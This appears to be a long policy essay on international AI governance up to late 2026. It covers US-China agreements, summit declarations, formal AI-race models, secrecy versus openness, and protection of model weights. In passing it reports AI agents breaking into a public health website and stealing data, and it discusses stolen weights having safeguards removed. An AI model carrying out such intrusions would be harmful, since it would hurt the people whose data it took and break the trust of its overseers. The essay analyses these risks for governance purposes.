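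Bostrom argues that his model of international share ownership is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world and 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake, so both would be extremely unequal. Foreign shareholders' votes also give them little control if the host government can override them, and Chinese officials will remember that Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, so that those countries could seize them if the host broke its promises. That would make the promises more believable, but it would also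 give thieves more places to attack.

Bostrom's model could be introduced quickly because it is close to what already exists, but for the same reason it does little by itself to slow development. In the version with a single company, the host country might even help that company gain a big lead by keeping chips from its competitors. Beijing could fairly describe that as an American national project with foreign shareholders. Belfield's partnership would give allies more say than a purely American project would, but China has no obvious reason to find it less threatening.

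None of the three gives the United States and China joint control. Goldstein and Salib have suggested that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. That would address the rivalry directly but would require them to share much more than they would under a cap. They seem unlikely to agree to it before they have made a simpler agreement work.

### What the IAEA and CERN comparisons show

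The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear facilities to check that states don't divert material to weapons. Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI, which would certify each country's regulation of frontier developers. A companion agreement would allow only certified countries to import advanced chips. The comparison supports him on several points. States have let foreign inspectors into sensitive facilities for decades. An agency can offer access to a technology in exchange for oversight, and inspectors can count chips, as they can enriched uranium.

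The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an imperfect model for a frontier AI agency because it mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only voluntary inspections of civilian sites, and the IAEA doesn't verify their arsenals. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China above all. Finke thinks the closest parallel is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which had detailed rules for Washington and Moscow to check each other's arsenals. But a thief could copy model weights onto a disk, which isn't possible with the missiles and bombers that inspectors counted under that treaty.

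The IAEA can't force a state to comply. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. A similar agency for AI could catch a smaller country secretly building a large computing cluster, but if the United States or China cheated, the agency would mainly alert the other.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that governments can pool money for decades to build machines that none of them would pay for alone. But its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have little reason to steal from each other. CERN also took 14 years to get its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, from approval in 1994 to startup in 2008. The laboratory is a good model for shared safety research but a poor one for a frontier project, which would have secrets to guard and rivals trying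 to get ahead of it.

### Would China accept second place?

A government will join an agreement only if it expects to do better with it than without it. The Center for American Progress says that a deal between the United States and China requires mutual self-interest but not trust. But if both countries slowed AI development equally, the leader would stay ahead, so the country behind might do better by refusing.

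Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay, they warned that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal, reasoning that China will find an agreement more attractive if continuing without one becomes worse for it.

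China can retaliate against American pressure. In 2025, President Trump started a trade war and then backed down after massive and effective Chinese retaliation, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China has since become less dependent on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes. A sharp decoupling would also hurt the United States, costing it over $1 trillion in lost sales over ten years, according to McFaul in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. But he also says that China depends on the world economy more than the United States depends on China, so pressure that other countries joined might work better than American pressure alone.

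Chips are the more promising source of leverage, because China still wants American ones and can't yet replace them. But Washington already restricts them heavily, so the controls would push China to sign an agreement only if Beijing believed that signing would get them loosened. The US government would have to be willing to do that. Many American politicians want to tighten the controls regardless of what China does, so Beijing may conclude that they would stay in place whatever it agreed to.

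The terms of a deal may matter more than the pressure on China to sign it. Under the plan from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would face the same low cap on new models, so the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train bigger ones. Plan A would give Chinese researchers American methods, but not as many chips as American researchers have. Either plan would make second place less frightening by removing much of the American lead. An agreement that preserved that lead would be easier to defend in Washington, but China would probably sign it only under the kind of pressure that failed in 2025.

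## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have agreed to much less than these proposals would require. Since 2023 they have signed several declarations and set up bodies that study and test AI, and in 2026 the United States and China promised to keep talking. Some rules bind developers in particular markets, but no international agreement limits how capable a model the two leading countries may build.

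### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the danger together. The declaration did not oblige them to do anything specific.

At the same summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and agreed with eight companies to test new models before release, according to InfoCom's *Ο Βρετανός πρωθυπουργός παρουσιάζει συμφωνία «ορόσημο» για τις δοκιμές της AI* (2023). China was not in that group. The deal was non-binding. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, said binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually but would take too long to write, according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*.

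The firmest promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*), and each company could choose its own level. A group of governments promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. China attended but didn't sign the governments' pledge, and the next summit produced no thresholds.

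At that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain thought the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough, whereas US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration at New Delhi that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it required so little. The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley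 and New Delhi summits, but the focus moved from dangerous capabilities towards access and growth.

Binding rules exist outside the summits. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights and democracy that the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, also lets governments exclude activities that protect national security. A secret state project could therefore fall outside both.

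### The United Nations and the safety institutes

A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research once a year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. The UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue doesn't negotiate rules and produces only a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body covers military AI. Even so, when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against them, joined only by Paraguay.

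The panel's work overlaps with a report that governments commissioned at Bletchley from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's second full edition came out in February 2026. Neither the panel nor the report makes recommendations. Both can give governments a common account of the risks, which helps more when governments disagree about the facts than when they agree on the facts but want different things.

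The international network of AI safety institutes does more practical work. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results, because a small difference in method or language can change a score. An exercise in 2025 tested agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. Later that year the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

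The network can't force a developer to hand over a model or cancel a release. Its members also have very different resources. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

But neither its money nor having the best testers in the network guaranteed the British institute access to American models. In September 2026 the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American testers had confirmed that the models didn't threaten American systems, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026).

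France tried to build something similar among the G7 countries, a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six members, and a White House official said the plan was vaguely defined and expressed concern about bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). France planned to try again in December.

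### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. President Xi Jinping made a similar case in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

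Joining could give a developing country training, cheap models and a say over standards that it would otherwise have to accept from others. It would not have to cut itself off from American technology unless the United States made it choose. A close American ally has more reason to stay out, since an organisation based in Shanghai could give China influence over those standards and might duplicate the UN's work. The United States objects to global governance of AI wherever the organisation is based.

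In early September 2026 China and every other G20 member also backed the Carolina Principles, an American text that discourages governments from creating new regulatory bodies for AI and urges them to consider the downsides of delaying new products. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the principles as non-binding and says the G20's leaders were due to adopt them formally in December. China can reconcile the principles with its own proposed organisation by saying that the organisation would help states cooperate and wouldn't regulate anybody. In that case, it would have no power over Chinese or American developers.

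### What the United States and China agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the talks, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

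Each government then published its own list of results. The White House wrote that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had also agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same item but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "in November 2026".

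The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's list keeps the old term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that when journalists asked, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", without agreeing to use it. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither government's item on the dialogue contains that commitment.

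The bigger weakness is that neither text defines an incident or obliges either government to report one. Washington had proposed a notification mechanism before the summit, but a channel is weaker because a government can choose not to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. For instance, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's records, the texts would not settle whether Washington had to tell Beijing, or how soon. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

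A permanent channel between the United States and China still seems worth having, because it might survive their next quarrel. The two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so officials have had to start again at least once. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

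Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

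The Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention military decisions. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, so that account doesn't show that the incident channel was working by then.

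Even if Bessent's account is exact, it leaves open how much a human must judge. An officer could take a minute to approve a list of a hundred targets picked by a program, and though a human was involved, he may have judged almost nothing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. American commanders would face the same temptation. The word "major" is also vague, and could exclude small drone attacks or air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

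Biden and Xi made a narrower but better documented promise when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House said both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons but rests on one official's description, so until both governments write it down, neither could easily accuse the other of breaking it.

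### Chip controls and American opposition to global rules

On the Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions, including those on overseas data centres, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. The licence rule for those data centres took effect the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said the military understanding would be insulated from the race for AI, and that keeping American developers ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

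Beijing went ahead with the meeting anyway. It had a reason to be patient, since the two governments had extended their trade truce by two months past its 10 November expiry and were still negotiating a broader deal. Its complaints about American control of AI were already public. Business Standard reported that in September a social media account linked to CCTV, the state broadcaster, accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. The November rule fits that complaint and could make Chinese officials more suspicious of even sincere American safety proposals.

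Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that could control or stifle AI, though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. In September, he had told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. On the China talks, Kratsios wrote that the United States is committed to dialogue but that dialogue cannot "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

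The administration will talk to China and may exchange warnings with it, but doesn't want a body that could order American developers to stop. These positions are compatible, but the second rules out most of what would turn talks into enforceable limits. A government that refuses outside authority over its developers can promise restraint but can't easily let anyone else enforce it.

### The middle powers and the British proposal

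Other governments have tried to go further. In September 2026, Norway and Finland led a statement by 20 countries and the EU (mitk.am counts 22 signatories) that called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories and calls the statement "just a call to action". Some signatories had pressing reasons. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN that OpenAI agents had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and stolen health data.

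Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a global body for "technological stability". According to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, the governments pushing hardest for controls mostly run countries that use AI rather than countries where the leading companies are based. They can regulate what those companies sell in their countries, but have little direct control over training runs in the United States or China.

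Britain didn't sign the September statement. A person familiar with its thinking told mitk.am's source that the government worried formal agreements would alienate the White House. But on 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" where it might improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

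Burnham wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would have four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public benefits from AI, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

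These would address some of the gaps in the US-China texts, especially the lack of any duty to report. But so far they are only aims, and the proposal doesn't say what a developer would have to disclose, who would appoint the experts, or what would happen to a company that refused them. Britain's institute was due to publish details of international standards before the G20 leaders met near Miami in December.

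The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham told the committee that this would be too late to agree on safeguards. By Amodei's estimate, a far more dangerous swarm of agents could appear before the compact meant to prevent it.

Support for the proposal was mostly general. According to the British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron had chaired a call on AI on 9 November at which Burnham outlined his G20 plans, and Burnham thanked him for his work on cooperation. Burnham also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. In its announcement, Downing Street named no government or company that had endorsed the compact.

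A separate British initiative has clearer backing from industry. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended, and Hassabis backed the principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, so supporting them doesn't commit a company to Burnham's guardrails.

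As of 4 December the G20 leaders had not met. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays Politico's reporting, no separate session on technology was expected, and British officials would instead promote the guardrails in private meetings. Some in the British government want to begin with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and leave a formal agreement for later. The standards could well succeed, since many are already under discussion, but a formal agreement would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. Like every G20 member, Britain has also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which discourage creating new regulators, so it would have to explain why independent checks don't require one.

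### How far each commitment goes

In the table, "talk" includes statements of intent. In an information exchange, parties pass on findings or warnings. A common standard is an expectation that applies equally to different parties, even if nobody can force them to meet it. A limit is enforceable only if somebody has the power to punish a breach.

| Commitment | Who is in it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
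| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Talk |
| Bletchley testing deal, 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and eight companies | Information exchange, voluntary |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 developers at first | Common standard, voluntary, with thresholds each company sets |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | About 60 and more than 80 countries | Talk |
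| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, reporting to all UN members | Information exchange |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members may attend | Talk |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Information exchange, with some work on common standards |
| China's organisation, as proposed in 2025 | Open to other states | Talk |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | All G20 members | Common standard, non-binding, against new regulators |
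| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Two states | Talk |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Two states | Information exchange, if they use it |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Two leaders, on Bessent's account | Talk |
| Norwegian-Finnish statement, September 2026 | 20 countries and the EU | Talk |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | Talk, though it could become a common standard |
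| EU AI Act | 27 states, binding companies that sell there | Enforceable limit, with military and security exemptions |
| US chip restrictions, November 2026 | One state, acting against another | Enforceable limit, but not an agreement |

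## Does secrecy make an AI race safer or more dangerous?

None of these agreements requires the United States or China to show the other what its developers can do. Sarah Kreps thinks a more transparent race might be safer, but in the best-known formal model of an AI race, transparency mostly makes the race more dangerous. Later models suggest that the effect depends on what rivals can see, in particular whether they can see each other slow down.

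### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

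A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the team behind has two options:

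- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also what overtaking is worth.

Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* − *D* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore settles at *s* = *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D* is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but show fewer steps.

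If *D* is 0.3 and *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The team behind then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it holds back (0.6 × 0.5) or speeds up (0.6 − 0.3), so it has no reason to speed up.

A lead of 0.3 means 30% of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody knows how to convert half a year's lead over China into that unit, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the formula shows why Amodei wants a larger lead and why his critics want less hostility. Both make the leader more careful, and halving the hostility (*e*) has exactly the same effect as doubling the lead (*D*).

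### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues then compare what happens when teams know more or less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| *μ* | *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
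|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut more corners on safety, because a strong team expects to win anyway. A reckless team therefore wins only if its rival is also weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, two closely matched teams cut corners even if both are strong. If capability varies a lot, close matches are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy.

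The last row shows the opposite. When enmity is low, a leader with a modest lead will take full precautions, but only if it knows it is ahead. The paper's abstract says simply that information increases the danger, and this exception appears only in the body.

Secrecy can't produce the safest condition, in which no team knows its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that condition was close to reality in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly. Hiding results from each other could at most move them from knowing every team's capability to knowing only their own.

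### When luck decides part of the race

In that model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance. A state that scores 0.3 higher than its rival wins 57% of the time at *m* = 1 and 95% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

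They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of *m* = 6, where a state whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 86% of the time. Below that, skipping precautions raises a state's chance of winning too little to justify the risk. Closely matched states therefore become much more careful when they know each other's capabilities, but less so when they don't, because a weak state still suspects that it is behind and takes the risk.

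Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development and secrecy is better near the end. It is hard to say which conclusion applies to frontier AI. More computing power produces better models fairly predictably, which suggests a decisive race. But followers keep catching up within months, so being first may not give a lasting advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to measure.

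They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and both become less careful. This version fits AI better, because a developer in second place can also lose control of a model.

A large lead may not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology until it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Stafford and others found that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

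### Seeing a rival stop

In all the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. As long as either firm is still advancing, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits.

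If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profit from going a little further no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and stop too.

If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may reasonably decide never to stop, which makes disaster certain. But faster detection isn't always better. When each firm is moderately confident that its rival is willing to stop at all, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast detection removes this problem.

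*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published by the same economists in September 2026 (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, a slower pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds.

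This is a drawback of holding finished models back for testing, which otherwise looked like the cheapest way to be careful. A six-month delay would give every developer six months in which its competitors couldn't tell whether it had broken a promise to slow down, unless it told a regulator or an embedded evaluator what it had. (Plan A's mutual research access would remove the lag altogether.)

The models can all be right, because they cover different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is almost as advanced may tempt a developer to cut corners, while learning that the rival has stopped may allow it to stop too. Ideally, a developer would prove that it had slowed down without revealing how advanced it was, but even bare compliance reports reveal some secrets. For frontier AI, the case for showing restraint seems stronger than the case for hiding capability. Developers already know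 from released systems that they are close to each other, so more secrecy would do little to reduce the temptation to cut corners, and it would make a real pause harder to see.

### What the models leave out

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team bears the burden of its own precautions, whereas a real developer can publish a safety method that makes precautions less burdensome for everyone, including its rivals. Teams in the model also can't sign an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that coordination could prevent a race to the bottom, and they note that secrecy can hinder the trust this would need.

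Theft is also missing from the model, because capabilities are fixed, but it is easy to add. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a theft cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. If the leader finds out, it lowers its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%. If it never finds out, it stays at 0.6, and the thief can overtake it and win with a safety level just under 0.5, which puts the chance of disaster slightly over 50%. Theft makes the race more dangerous in both cases, so someone who wants openness about most things still has a reason to guard model weights.

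The models also assume that a team with no information about its rival knows how likely each possibility is. But governments can be badly wrong about a rival, and the rival may be deceiving them.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

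American secrecy helped prolong the mistaken belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had evidence from U-2 spy planes that made him doubt the gap, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed what it had. That is plausible, but the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew what the Soviets had. Correcting a false belief may do little to slow a programme once a government has committed money and factories to it.

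In other examples, openness sped up a race or secrecy prevented one. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that anyone could track, led Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme, which succeeded four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. All these cases illustrate the theory rather than test it, because the people who proposed it also chose the cases.

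Nobody outside the Soviet Union could check Khrushchev's public boast, and a claim about an unreleased AI model has the same problem. If a Chinese company falsely announced that it had overtaken the American developers, Washington might rush to catch up. An independent tester could prevent that by checking the claim, without having to publish the details.

### Bostrom on kinds of openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) assessed different kinds of openness separately. Most leading developers published much of their research at the time, and Bostrom worried about what would happen if they still did so when AI became very advanced.

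Bostrom's main concern was openness about science and source code. If everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate developers, and the race gets closer. Suppose a leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it controllable. In a close race, taking those six months would give the lead to somebody less careful. The developer also couldn't adopt a safety measure that made its AI a hundred times slower without falling behind. Open code makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself, but he thought that a close race between many developers was worse for humanity's survival overall.

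He saw less harm in publishing early, since the information would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. A developer could be open at first and closed later, as OpenAI has been with its most capable models. But a developer can't reassure anyone by promising openness if it is free to withdraw the promise.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, provided it didn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for checking safety, because a developer soon finds out if its model can't do a task but can fool itself for a long time about whether the model is safe. Bostrom also favoured openness about a developer's goals, plans and governance. If rivals believe they will share in a developer's success, they have less reason to cut corners to beat it, which amounts to lowering *e* in the race model.

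He had mixed views on openness about capabilities. It helps governments and the public prepare, and helps officials see when they might want to take over a project. But it could also intensify the race.

Part of this analysis is out of date, because Bostrom described computing power as fairly widely distributed, and American developers now have roughly 9 to 16 times as much as Chinese ones. If American developers published their methods today, the gap with China would narrow but probably not close. Each American company might lose more of its lead over other American companies than over Chinese ones, which would leave it much less free to slow down alone.

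### Protecting weights and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't correct it or switch it off. Stolen algorithmic secrets do damage more slowly, because the thief still needs chips and time to train a model, but they can help with every later model the thief trains.

RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers that it should stop:

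- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what SL5 would have to withstand. An agency with more than 1,000 staff might spend years on an operation. Its hackers could attack the network while its spies recruit employees. Other specialists could tamper with hardware before delivery and analyse a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to the model's design.

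Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that a national AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. Even then, most employees wouldn't have to work in a sealed facility, because most of their work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. A developer can therefore tightly restrict a few rooms and people while the rest of its researchers publish safety work.

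Insiders remain a problem. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so ordinary security clearances could exclude or delay many of the people a developer most wants to hire. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency adopted measures that don't depend on guessing who is disloyal. It began requiring two people to approve sensitive decisions and monitoring all staff for unusual behaviour.

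Selling access to a model creates another weakness. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Distillation doesn't require the weights, so it would still be possible even if they were perfectly secure. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation takes about six months off the American lead.

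There is little public evidence about which level any frontier developer has reached. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of weights in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, and said the new standard did not cover sophisticated state operations. An outside test might find that the actual protection differs from what the company intended.

Detailed security audits would help thieves, so developers have a good reason not to publish them. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's security is strong or weak. Auditors with security clearances could grade each developer against RAND's security levels. The government might have to keep even the grades secret, since thieves could use a published list to choose which company to attack first.

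### What to keep secret, share or publish

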